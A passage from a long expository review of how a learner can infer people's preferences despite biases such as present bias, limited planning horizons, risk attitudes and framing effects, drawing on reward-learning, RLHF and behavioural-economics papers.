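| The same choice, 100 days later | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest sum tomorrow in place of €10 today | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Everyone in this example is too present-biased to wait for the other restaurant, so the first choice reveals nothing. The delayed choice shows which restaurant they like better, whatever β is. The question about money has four possible answers, from €11.22 to €16.84, and each corresponds to one value of β. A learner that maximised the total would ask about money and learn nothing about the restaurants.

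However, choosing environments only to learn about the reward can also be a mistake. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) found that, in experiments generally, a learner with wrong beliefs about a nuisance parameter can move further from the truth about the quantity it is meant to estimate. The paper calls this negative interference.

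Suppose the learner can't delay the meals, and it gives only a 5% probability to β = 0.7 and 95% to no present bias. It expects the choice between the mediocre restaurant tonight and the other restaurant tomorrow to yield 0.85 bits about the person's taste. The choice between €10 today and €11 tomorrow would yield none, so it offers the meals. The person is in fact present-biased and prefers the other restaurant, but picks the mediocre one tonight. The learner's probability that they prefer the other restaurant falls from 50% to 5%.

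The learner can still recover by offering the choice between sums of money. It has two competing explanations, a dislike of the other restaurant and a present bias, so this choice would now provide 0.18 bits of information about the person's taste. If the person takes the €10 today, they must be present-biased, and the probability that they prefer the other restaurant returns to 50%. But a learner that stops once it is 95% sure will never offer this choice.

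Averaged over the learner's own beliefs, an observation never reduces its knowledge, but it can mislead the learner about people whose bias the learner thought unlikely. Sloman and colleagues prove that in some models there is no limit to how far the learner can be misled, and that better estimates of the nuisance parameter, here the bias, reduce the risk. They conclude that the learner faces a dilemma, because observations used to estimate the bias can't be used to learn the reward. The delayed meals avoid this dilemma because β doesn't affect that choice. So a learner should first look for environments where the bias can't affect what the person does, and measure the bias if it can't find any.

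### Measuring a bias when the rewards are known

In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) choose environments to learn about people's limitations instead of their rewards. They use a planning game called Mouselab, in which a player picks a path through a branching tree. Each point on the tree hides a reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4, and the player can pay 1 to reveal it before choosing a path. The six types of simulated player look one, two or three steps ahead and remember either the last two or the last five rewards they revealed.

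The table shows how often the most probable type was the right one, for binary trees of different depths.

| Depth of the tree | Correct type |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 88% |

With the shallowest tree, the learner did no better than guessing among the six types of player, but Dubey and colleagues report that it was perfect at recognising players who look one step ahead and remember two rewards. The learner may have given this same answer every time because behaviour in that tree revealed nothing about a player's type. It would then be right about every player of that type and wrong about all the others, which matches the results. This explanation is more likely than Dubey and colleagues' suggestion that small trees are enough to identify simple strategies.

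The best tree depends on the goal. The tree of depth 5 gave the most information about five of the six types, but trees of depth 3 or 4 gave more information per click, which matters if players get tired. In this small set of trees, choosing the deepest one would have worked as well as the full calculation. The learner picked one tree in advance and didn't use a player's behaviour to choose the next.

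### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues infer rewards and biases together. Their model has five unknowns: how much the person values each place to eat, what they believe about which places are open, how strongly they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how noisy their choices are. The researchers start by treating all values in a fixed range as equally likely, then compute the probability of every combination on a grid.

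In the model, the person multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the strength of the discounting. A naive person expects to keep valuing the options as they do now. A sophisticated person knows that a doughnut shop will be harder to resist close up, and may take a longer route to avoid it.

Suppose a naive person walks towards a café five steps away, and the path passes a doughnut shop that was three steps away at the start. When the shop is one step away and the café three, they go in for a doughnut. If k is 1, setting out for the café means that they value it more than 1.5 times as much as the doughnut, because (1 + 5)/(1 + 3) is 1.5. Going in for the doughnut means that they value the café less than twice as much as the doughnut, because (1 + 3)/(1 + 1) is 2. So the failed trip gives both a lower and an upper limit on how much they like the café relative to the doughnut.

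A learner that doesn't know k has to consider a range of combinations of k and the café's value relative to the doughnut's. If k = 0.1, the café must be worth between 1.15 and 1.18 times as much as the doughnut, and if k = 10, between 1.65 and 2.82 times as much. Evans and colleagues found the same relationship in their model, where a more tempting doughnut shop had to be paired with a more valuable café.

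A different map could narrow this down, with the doughnut shop five steps away in one direction and the café ten steps away in the other. With k = 0.1, the person goes to the café only if it is worth at least 1.33 times as much as the doughnut, which the first trip has already ruled out. With k = 10, they go if it is worth at least 1.98 times as much, which is still possible. A trip to the café would therefore rule out the weak discounting and, surprisingly, be evidence that the person is more easily tempted, because only an easily tempted person could like the café so much and still have given in on the first map.

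Evans and colleagues didn't choose their maps this way, but they tested whether people draw similar conclusions. They told 120 people that the figure on the map knew which places were open, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. When the figure then ended up in the doughnut shop, people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. When it took a long way round to the café, they thought it was avoiding temptation. The model's three leading explanations of each trip also matched those of people who weren't given this background.

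The model's 59% probability that the figure preferred the café depended partly on how noisy the figure's behaviour was assumed to be, and rose when very noisy behaviour was assumed to be less likely. The experiments show that the model's inferences were somewhat similar to people's, but not that either were correct, because the figure on the map had no real preferences.

### Learning how patient people are

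In the 2024 paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, a learner infers one reward and several unknown discount factors by watching different people in the same environment. It assumes that they share a reward but differ in patience. For example, doctors might agree on what is good for a patient but disagree on how quickly to take them off a ventilator.

In the paper's toy example, two people were not enough to determine the discount factors. With three, the true combination was the only one that fit on a grid with steps of 0.01. Each additional person adds an equation for every state and action, but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor. Adding people therefore tends to reduce the number of combinations that fit, though this isn't guaranteed if the equations repeat one another.

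This result assumes noisily optimal people, a known noise level and exact policies. For people who choose optimally, the paper's other algorithm ranked the discount factors correctly but didn't recover their values.

The learner in this work doesn't choose environments, but the same count suggests it could watch one person in several environments instead of watching several people. A new environment adds as many equations as a new person does, without adding a discount factor. Watching one person also avoids the assumption that different people want the same things, which is hard to check when they may differ in patience.

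If the payoffs are known, a learner that chooses its own questions needs only a few. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) proves that, for a class of models that meet certain conditions, such a learner can find a single discounting parameter to within ε after O(log(1/ε)) questions by using binary search. For example, the learner can ask whether someone would rather have €5 today or €10 tomorrow. If they choose to wait, their discount factor is above 0.5, and the next question raises today's offer to €7.50. Six questions are enough to find the discount factor to within 0.01.

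Two searches would find both parameters of the present-biased person at the start of this section. In the first, the learner delays both payments, so β cancels and only δ matters. In the second, it makes the smaller payment immediate, which gives β times δ.

Knowing the form of the bias also helps a learner that can't choose its questions. Chase and Prasad measure the difficulty of learning from randomly drawn choices by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of choices for which a model can produce every possible pattern of answers. The number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to it. For payment plans that cover 365 days, the VC dimension is at least 364 if the learner assumes only that later days get less weight. If the learner can assume the quasi-hyperbolic model, Chase and Prasad's formula gives at most 16. But a learner that assumes the wrong curve may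 estimate its parameters precisely and still misjudge the person.

### Learning how people feel about risk

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function U. The person maximises the expected value of U applied to the total reward they collect. They care only about the average total if U is a straight line, and they avoid risk if U flattens out as the total grows.

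In this model, someone's choice can depend on what they have already earned. A person who has earned nothing may take a certain €50 over a gamble for €150, but gamble if they already have €1,000. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small game, and ten gave answers that depended on their earnings. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would miss this because it assumes that choices depend only on the current state.

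Even when the learner knows the reward, a person's behaviour in one environment is not enough to determine their utility function U. Someone who takes a guaranteed €50 over an even chance of €150 might also have taken €30, or might have refused anything below €49. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit all of a person's behaviour in one environment but share no optimal policy in another. They also prove that the person's optimal policies in all possible environments, with all possible rewards, determine U exactly.

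The learner can use gambles to measure the utility of any total, by finding the probability at which the person is indifferent between receiving that total for certain and gambling on the largest possible one. If the person is indifferent between €50 for certain and a 60% chance of the maximum, then U(50) is 60% of the maximum's utility. Amin and Singh use much the same gambles, but they measure how much each state is worth and assume that the person maximises average reward.

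A single gamble can't measure both how much a person values an outcome and their attitude to risk. Suppose someone is indifferent between visiting a restaurant and a gamble with equal chances of the best state, worth 1, and the worst state, worth 0. They may value the restaurant at 0.5 and be neutral about risk, or value it at 0.25 and be risk-averse, with U(x) = √x, since √0.25 = 0.5. A choice without risk, between three visits to the restaurant and one to the best state, distinguishes these cases. In the first case, the person takes the three visits, which are worth 1.5 to them in total. In the second, they take the best state, because the three visits are worth only 0.75.

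This works because U never changes which of two certain totals is larger. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in an environment without chance, a person of this kind behaves as if neutral about risk. Such environments reveal the reward whatever the person's attitude to risk, so they serve the same purpose here as the delayed payments did for present bias. Lazzati and Metelli consider learning the reward and U together the most interesting version of the problem, but leave it for later work. Their algorithms take the environments as given. With them, halving the permitted loss can require 16 times as many demonstrations.

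*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) comes closest to choosing environments to learn both a person's preferences and their bias. The learner has a finite list of candidate models of the person, each with a cost for every state, a way of judging risk and, in one version, a discount factor. In the simulations, the person judges an option by a weighted sum of its average cost and its average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst 50%. The learner sets the probabilities of the outcomes, and the person picks the best option given those probabilities, without error.

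In this example with three candidates, the large loss has a disutility of 1, and the moderate loss has a disutility of either 0.5 or 0.3. The table shows which loss each person would rather risk.

| Candidate | 30% risk of the moderate loss, or 12% risk of the large one | Certain moderate loss, or 20% risk of the large one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the average; moderate loss costs 0.5 | large | large |
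| Looks at the worst 20% of cases; moderate loss costs 0.5 | moderate | moderate |
| Looks at the average; moderate loss costs 0.3 | moderate | large |

If someone risks the moderate loss in the first choice, they may be averse to risk or just not mind the moderate loss much. The second choice shows which explanation is correct.

Cheng and colleagues prove that an environment of this kind exists for any two different candidates, under some technical conditions. For instance, there must be at least three different costs. With only two, everyone minimises the chance of the worse outcome, so attitudes to risk don't affect choices.

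Their learner weights each candidate by exp(−k × regret), where k is a learning rate (unrelated to discounting) and regret is the total value the person's choices would have lost them if that candidate were correct. For each environment, it takes the two candidates with the largest weights and calculates how much a person matching each candidate would lose by making the other's choice. It then picks the environment where the product of these two losses is largest. The product is large only if both would lose a lot by swapping choices, which should also make the answer less sensitive to small errors. Another version uses the weighted average of the product over all pairs of candidates.

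The simulations used 36 candidates and 500 environments. Choosing environments at random took up to 5,000 rounds to settle on the true candidate, and both selection rules were much faster. Learning took longer when the discount factor was unknown. Cheng and colleagues have automated investment advice in mind and acknowledge that no client will answer hundreds of questions. A higher k makes the learner commit sooner, but possibly to the wrong candidate.

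Cheng and colleagues also tested what happens if the true candidate isn't on the list. The person looked only at the worst 76% of cases, and the nearest candidates on the list were 74% and 78%. The learner eventually settled on a single candidate when the selection rules chose the environments, but not when the environments were random. They count this in favour of choosing environments. But 76% is exactly halfway between 74% and 78%, so a learner that remains split between those two may be giving the better answer.

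### How many environments are enough?

Cheng and colleagues prove that the weight of the true candidate approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, but only for environments drawn at random, and they don't say how many rounds this takes. Their evidence that choosing environments helps comes only from simulation. Tung and colleagues also search for informative environments, but their method learns only the reward and assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. There seems to be no published algorithm that chooses environments when both the reward and the bias are uncertain and has a useful upper bound on how many environments it needs.

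Cheng and colleagues' theorem implies a crude upper limit on the number of environments needed. If the person never errs, an environment that separates two candidates always rules out at least one of them. The learner can therefore eliminate candidates one at a time, so 36 candidates take at most 35 environments. But each additional unknown multiplies the number of candidates. Five restaurants with ten possible values each, together with ten possible strengths of bias, make a million candidates and a limit of 999,999 environments.

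When the learner knows the costs and is unsure only about the person's attitude to risk, a single environment can be enough to identify that attitude. Cheng and colleagues construct one with as many options as there are candidate attitudes, where each option is best for exactly one candidate. With 36 candidates, the person would have to find the best of 36 gambles, and Cheng and colleagues avoid long menus partly because people may choose badly from them.

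For biases about time, combining two earlier results gives a much better limit on the number of tasks needed. The bonus search of Amin and colleagues measures every state's reward to within 0.01 in seven tasks, even if the learner doesn't know how patient the person is. The learner can then use Chase and Prasad's binary search to measure the person's discounting in about six more tasks. The total still grows only with log(1/ε), and large bonuses in the second search would reduce the effect of small errors from the first.

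The same approach should work for Lazzati and Metelli's model of risk, because the bonus search involves no gambles. The learner would first measure the rewards, then use gambles between known totals to measure U. This would take more questions than measuring a single discount factor, because U is a whole curve.

Both combinations need an environment where the bias has no effect, and the learner can identify one only if the form of the bias is known. They also require the other conditions of the bonus search, including that the person never slips and that leaving a state carries no penalty.

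## Can the bias be learned instead of assumed?

If the learner doesn't know what form a person's bias takes, it can try to find out by watching them in tasks where it already knows what they want. Researchers call this calibration. In a computer game, for example, the reward is the number of points on the screen. If a player who wants points keeps missing them in the same way, the cause must lie in how they plan. The learner models this planning process and uses the model to interpret what the person does in tasks where the reward is unknown.

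Suppose the learner wants to know whether a tourist prefers galleries or gardens. The left road from the station passes a gallery after two steps and gardens after four and five steps. The right road passes a garden after two steps and galleries after four and five steps. The tourist goes left. The learner knows that the tourist plans either three or eight steps ahead, but not which.

| Planning horizon | What the tourist compares | What going left implies |
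|---|---|---|
| Three steps | one gallery with one garden | prefers galleries |
| Eight steps | one gallery and two gardens with one garden and two galleries | prefers gardens |

Watching the tourist at the same junction again wouldn't help, so the learner replaces the sights with points, putting 2 points after two steps on the left and 5 points after five steps on the right. Someone who plans eight steps ahead goes right, while someone who plans three steps ahead doesn't take the 5 points into account and goes left. If the tourist goes left, the learner can infer that they plan three steps ahead and prefer galleries.

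### Two ways to learn a planner

The learner in this example only had to choose between two horizons. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could manage without any list of possible biases. Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate the repeated updates of value iteration.

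Because the network is differentiable, the learner can calculate how a small change to the reward or to the network's settings would change the policy. It can then hold the reward fixed and adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward.

The first algorithm needs some tasks with known rewards. It trains the network on those tasks, freezes it, and then adjusts the reward in each remaining task until the network's policy matches what the person did.

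The second algorithm has no known rewards and assumes instead that the person is close to optimal:

1. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent.
2. It uses this network to get a first estimate of the person's rewards.
3. It adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour better.

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on 14-by-14 grids where seven squares had positive or negative rewards and moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. They simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones: a short-sighted planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, and two that overestimated or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. They also made a version of each with Boltzmann noise. Both algorithms received 8,000 policies, and the first also received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

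They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring what percentage of the best possible true reward the plan collected. The table averages their percentages over the demonstrators.

| Learner | Six demonstrators without noise | The same six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
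| Network learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network learned from an optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, built for an optimal person | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Both learning algorithms did better overall than either fixed assumption. But without noise they did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator often still ends up on the best square, and that knowing that square is nearly enough to plan well. Much of the overall gain came from handling both noisy and noise-free demonstrators well, which neither fixed assumption did.

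The clearest evidence that a systematic bias can be learned comes from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the learner scored about 99% on both, compared with 77% and 75% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality.

Known rewards helped less than one might expect. The first algorithm beat the second by only three points on average and did worse on the overconfident demonstrators, perhaps because it didn't start from an optimal planner. It could have used both the known rewards and an optimal starting planner, but Shah and colleagues don't report testing that combination.

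In the last row, an exact planner that assumed the demonstrator was optimal beat both learning algorithms on every noise-free demonstrator, even the biased ones. It failed on most of the noisy ones, but an exact planner with Boltzmann noise would be a fairer comparison there, and the paper doesn't report results for one. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximating the planner with a network outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, and that the approach needs better differentiable planners to be practical.

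All of this was done in simulation, with far more demonstrations than one person could provide. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah called the version with known rewards "unrealistic in practice". He still expected that AI systems would need to infer what people want, but doubted that this paper would matter for aligning advanced AI.

### What each assumption rules out

Shah and colleagues also ran the second algorithm without its optimal start, so only the demonstrators' behaviour constrained the planner and the rewards. The inferred rewards earned about 3% of the maximum, roughly what random rewards would earn, as the impossibility theorem would lead us to expect. Yet for all twelve demonstrators, this version best predicted their actions after the walls had moved. With the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, against 64% for the version with the optimal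 start. Good predictions in new environments are therefore not evidence that a learner has found the right reward.

Both algorithms assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is meant to exclude planners that store a separate routine for each map, but such a planner is technically still a single planner. Shah told Filan that he couldn't state the assumption formally, and that it amounts to assuming that the planner is reasonably simple. In practice, the researchers used one network for all the maps and penalised large weights.

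Known rewards rule out the sign-flipped explanation, because a planner that minimises reward would avoid the points. Assuming near-optimality also makes that explanation less likely, but doesn't rule it out, because the assumption only sets where training starts. Filan pointed out that the assumption's strength depends on details such as how long training lasts, and suggested penalising the network for moving away from the optimal planner. Either version of the assumption could mislead the learner about someone who is far from optimal, such as a diner who always picks the nearest restaurant.

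### Which tasks to set, and when to stop

The tasks in these experiments were random. A learner that can choose them should set tasks in which the remaining candidate planners would behave differently. To measure a planning horizon, for instance, it could put a small prize one step away and a large one farther away, then move the large one closer or farther depending on which prize the person chose. With 16 possible horizons, a binary search takes four tasks if the person never makes a mistake.

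When less is known about the bias, the learner needs tasks with different goals. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used known rewards to learn people's false beliefs about the dynamics. If the only task is to reach one target, a belief that every action leads straight there can explain anything the person does. A second target rules out this explanation, because the same action can't lead straight to both. In their simulations, the learned beliefs became more accurate with more tasks, and a standard algorithm using them inferred accurate rewards from misguided behaviour.

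The tourist example shows when to stop calibrating. Suppose both tastes and both horizons are equally likely at first, and the tourist takes the wrong road 10% of the time. They go left on the sightseeing trip and take the 2 points in every calibration task. The table shows how much information about their taste the learner can expect from its next observation.

| Watched so far | Probability that they prefer galleries | Bits from another calibration task | Bits from another sightseeing trip |
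|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 50% | 0.32 | 0 |
| One trip, one calibration task | 82% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One trip, two calibration tasks | 89% | 0.004 | 0.18 |

After two calibration tasks, the learner should go back to watching the tourist sightsee. More calibration could never raise the probability above 90%, because the tourist may have made a mistake on the one sightseeing trip the learner has seen.

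Before the first trip, a calibration task gives no information about taste, and a trip gives none either while both horizons are equally likely. A rule that considers only the next observation would score both at zero, so the learner has to plan at least two observations ahead or start with either one.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studies a related decision. Its learner recommends conferences to a student without seeing how useful the papers are. At each step, it can either make a recommendation or ask one of three professors to compare two types of paper. It plans several steps ahead, so it asks only when the answer seems worth giving up a recommendation. Over 1,000 steps, it earned more reward than learners that stopped asking after 50, 100 or 200 steps, and it estimated the papers' value more accurately.

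The comparison favors the flexible learner, though. The other learners could use only the middle professor, who in the paper's example would pick the most useful type of paper over the least useful one just 52% of the time. The flexible learner was also given each professor's reliability in advance, which is the kind of information calibration is supposed to provide.

### Does a game show how people plan in life?

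Calibration works only if people plan the same way for their own rewards as for assigned ones. Ghosal and colleagues tested part of this by having seven people each pursue five assigned rewards. They estimated how reliably each person chose, using data from four of the rewards, and used that estimate to infer the fifth. The benefit of using the estimate was clearest when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. This shows that a person's error rate carries over from one assigned goal to another in the same game, but not that it carries over to their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes researchers can get someone to adopt an assigned reward.

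Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Judging by the fitted model, people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When a program converted their key presses into actions that would have the effects they seemed to expect, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. The model evidently captured something real about how they played, though slow reactions might have produced the same pattern as a false belief about the game's speed. The study didn't try to infer anyone's reward, and it used the same game for calibration and testing.

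The planner may well be different outside the game. Shah and colleagues note that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, because they rely on rules of thumb specific to each. For example, someone may plan many moves ahead in chess but buy lunch at the first place they pass.

The stated reward may also differ from the person's real one. Suppose the tourist plans eight steps ahead but is bored with the game and takes the nearby 2 points to finish sooner. The learner infers that they plan only three steps ahead and therefore prefer galleries, when they really prefer gardens. More calibration tasks would make the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion, since the tourist would presumably be at least as bored during them.

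Real payments would give people a reason to care. Filan suggested paying in lottery tickets, because two tickets double the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one, even to someone who values a second thousand pounds less than the first. But this assumes that people weigh probabilities correctly. Under Tversky and Kahneman's curve, people treat a 1% chance of winning as 5.5% and a 2% chance as 8.1%, so they would value two tickets at less than twice as much as one. Researchers would need to know about this bias before using tickets to measure others.

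### Adjusting for bias one judgement at a time

A different approach is to estimate which of a person's choices are unreliable and give those less weight. This is useful to developers of language models, who often train their models on people's comparisons of two answers. The usual method fits a reward to these comparisons by assuming people are Boltzmann-rational, with the same rationality parameter β for every judgement. Some researchers let β vary between annotators and, more recently, between types of context, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

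Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every judgement its own β. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

In the larger of their two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A judgement with a 30% chance of bias therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.05. This comes close to keeping some judgements and discarding the rest. Unlike a learned planner, it doesn't work out what the person would have chosen without the bias.

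The larger experiment used about 29,000 multiple-choice problems covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues paired the least biased answer to each problem with the most biased one, and simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased answer. They then trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences and measured how often it gave the unbiased answer to new problems. Before this training, it gave the unbiased answer 42% of the time.

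| Biased judgements for each unbiased one | Same β for all | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

The method also helped a second model, Qwen3 8B, which went from 46% before training to 60% after. In a smaller experiment, the method had a similar advantage over a fixed β, but with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

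The result depended on how well the judging model recognised each bias. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. Looking only at whether a question was likely to provoke a bias didn't work either, because this gave people who had avoided the bias the same weight as people who had shown it.

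The judging model adds knowledge about human biases that the comparisons don't contain. This is similar to Armstrong's proposal to tell a machine to treat psychology research as roughly true. Horter and colleagues still needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the model's scores where it was systematically wrong, and they chose k and θ using problems with known answers.

No person made any of the judgements in these experiments. Every problem had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct, and the training data always included at least one judgement favouring it. If every annotator shared a bias, discarding the biased judgements would leave nothing to learn from. A case like anchoring on the price of chocolate has no answer key, so the judging model would need a normative assumption. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but consider the method justified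 where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

Another method works without known answers or a judging model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates each annotator's reliability and the true preferences together, from how the annotators disagree. The algorithm can expose a careless annotator, but it can't easily expose a mistake that most people make. In a famous experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. An algorithm that learned only from their disagreements would probably rate the few who answered correctly as unreliable.

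## What can be learned by changing how a choice is presented?

Offering the same choice in two ways may make it easier to find a mistake that most people share. Suppose a company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If customers have to tick a box to allow this, 40% tick it. If the box is already ticked and they have to clear it to refuse, 65% leave it ticked. Both forms offer the same options, yet at least a quarter of the customers would choose differently depending on which form they got.

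This invented example comes from *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018), which calls the ticked box a frame. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that doesn't change what the options are worth to people. The order of the options, their wording and when people decide can also be frames. A learner can treat frames as part of the environment, and they are often the easiest part to change.

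### Which differences are only presentation?

The customers' choices don't show that the box is a frame. A person's choice can also change with the season, from hot chocolate in winter to ice cream in summer, but Goldin and Reck don't count this as a framing effect, because the season affects how much the person wants each one.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest separating what a person gets from the act of choosing it. Their test is whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice on the person's behalf. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so colour can be part of what the person gets. The ticked box and the moment of decision change when somebody else chooses, so they belong to the act of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel call such features ancillary conditions. They accept that other economists may classify features differently,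 and their method works with any classification.

Under this method, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the frame. The bidder from the earlier auction offered €50 for milk chocolate after hearing the number 60 and €30 after hearing 0. If the number is a frame, the chocolate is unambiguously better than any sum below €30 and unambiguously worse than any sum above €50. For sums between €30 and €50, the bidder's choice depends on the number, so the method gives no ranking.

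Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings are never circular, provided the data cover every finite menu of the options. They also prove that any other rule that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options. But trying more frames can't make the ranking more complete. If a larger number raised the bid to €70, the unranked range would widen to €30 to €70. In the earlier algorithms, a new environment could only rule out more rewards, because those algorithms assumed a planner that explained every choice. Bernheim and Rangel don't assume a planner, so when choices between two options conflict, the options are left unranked.

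To narrow the range, someone has to decide to ignore some frames, perhaps because they confuse or manipulate people. This decision can be controversial, for example when a person picks one option a day ahead and the other when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because people only fully appreciate a reward when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice can't determine which view is right.

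### What the unaffected people show

Goldin and Reck get further by adding assumptions about the people and by asking about groups instead of individuals. In the example of the data form, they assume that:

1. The form doesn't change what customers prefer.
2. Which form a customer sees has nothing to do with how they would choose.
3. Anyone who would choose the same way on both forms prefers what they choose.
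4. Nobody is contrary, allowing the use of their data only when the box is empty.

Each customer sees only one form, but the two percentages are then enough to work out the size of three groups.

| Group | Evidence | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Would allow it on either form | 40% tick the empty box | 40% |
| Would refuse on either form | 35% clear the ticked box | 35% |
| Would leave the box as it is | everyone else | 25% |

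So 75% of customers are consistent, and 53% of those (40 out of 75) prefer to allow it.

A single choice shows what a customer wants only if it goes against the form's default. A customer who ticks an empty box wants to allow the use of their data, but if they leave a ticked box alone, the probability that they would also have ticked it themselves is only 62% (40 out of 65). Showing everyone both forms would identify the consistent customers directly, though Goldin and Reck point out that the order in which people see two frames can affect what they choose.

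The third assumption is normative. It rules out the sign-flipped explanation, in which customers always pick the worst option. Changing the frame alone can't rule this out, because such customers would be just as consistent.

The other 25% leave the box as it is, so we can't tell from their choices what they prefer. If none of them wants to share their data, 40% of all customers want to, and if all of them do, 65% want to. The answer would be much less certain if some customers always changed the box. The same data would fit if 5% of customers always allowed the use of their data, 60% always left the box as it was and 35% always changed it. We would then know the preferences of only 5% of customers, so the share who want to allow it could be anything from 5% to 100%.

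### Employees who follow the default

Goldin and Reck applied this to pension plans at a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join the plan, and 49.1% of them did. The firm then began to enrol people automatically unless they opted out, and participation rose to 85.9%. By the same calculation, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to join. The table shows how the estimate for all employees depends on what we assume about the inconsistent employees.

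| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| No keener to join than consistent employees | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because the choice matters little to them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

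The data give some support to the second row. In groups where employees were more often consistent, more people tended to prefer joining. This suggests that consistent employees are more likely to want to join, though the pattern may differ within each group. The last two rows rest on different theories of why people follow defaults. Both imply that a clear majority wanted to join, but their estimates for employees whose preferences the default hides differ by about 15 percentage points.

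A learner could reduce this uncertainty by changing how easily the frame sways people. Goldin and Reck suggest, for example, varying the time pressure. They call this a decision quality instrument and illustrate it with more invented numbers for the data form. Suppose the original percentages came from customers in a hurry, and other customers have plenty of time.

| | Allow it, empty box | Allow it, ticked box | Consistent | Consistent customers who prefer to allow it |
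|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% |
| Plenty of time | 45% | 50% | 95% | 47% |

With more time, another 20% of customers become consistent, and only a quarter of those want to allow the use of their data. The share of all customers who want to allow it must therefore lie between 45% and 50%. Assuming that everyone was like the customers who were consistent in a hurry would have put the share at 53%, wrongly suggesting a majority. The range of 45% to 50% also depends on the assumptions that time pressure doesn't change what people prefer and that extra time makes nobody less consistent.

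The method misses any bias that affects people in the same way under every frame. The present-biased person who accepts €10 today over €11 tomorrow, but would wait if both payments were 100 days later, might make the same choice whichever payment was the default. Goldin and Reck's method would then count them as consistent and conclude that they prefer the €10. Some employees may also have turned down the pension under both policies only because they were short-sighted. Goldin and Reck suggest varying the dates as well as the default, which would expose the present bias, but a learner has to suspect a bias before it can choose a frame that reveals it.

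### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Economists also run experiments where a computer chooses each question based on the person's previous answers. These experiments vary the amounts and dates on offer as well as the presentation. One method, dynamically optimised sequential experimentation (DOSE), starts with a model of how people choose and a probability for each possible setting of the model. It then picks questions by expected information gain, as some of the earlier algorithms do with environments. It also allows for mistakes in the answers.

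Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2022), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, used DOSE to measure how people feel about losses. Whether an outcome is a loss depends partly on presentation. Someone who receives $15 and then gambles on winning $10 or losing $12 will end up with $25 or $3, both more than they started with. In the model, a gain of x counts as x^ρ and a loss of x counts as −λx^ρ. A person is loss averse if λ is above 1 and loss tolerant if it is below 1. For gains, a ρ below 1 means the person avoids risk.

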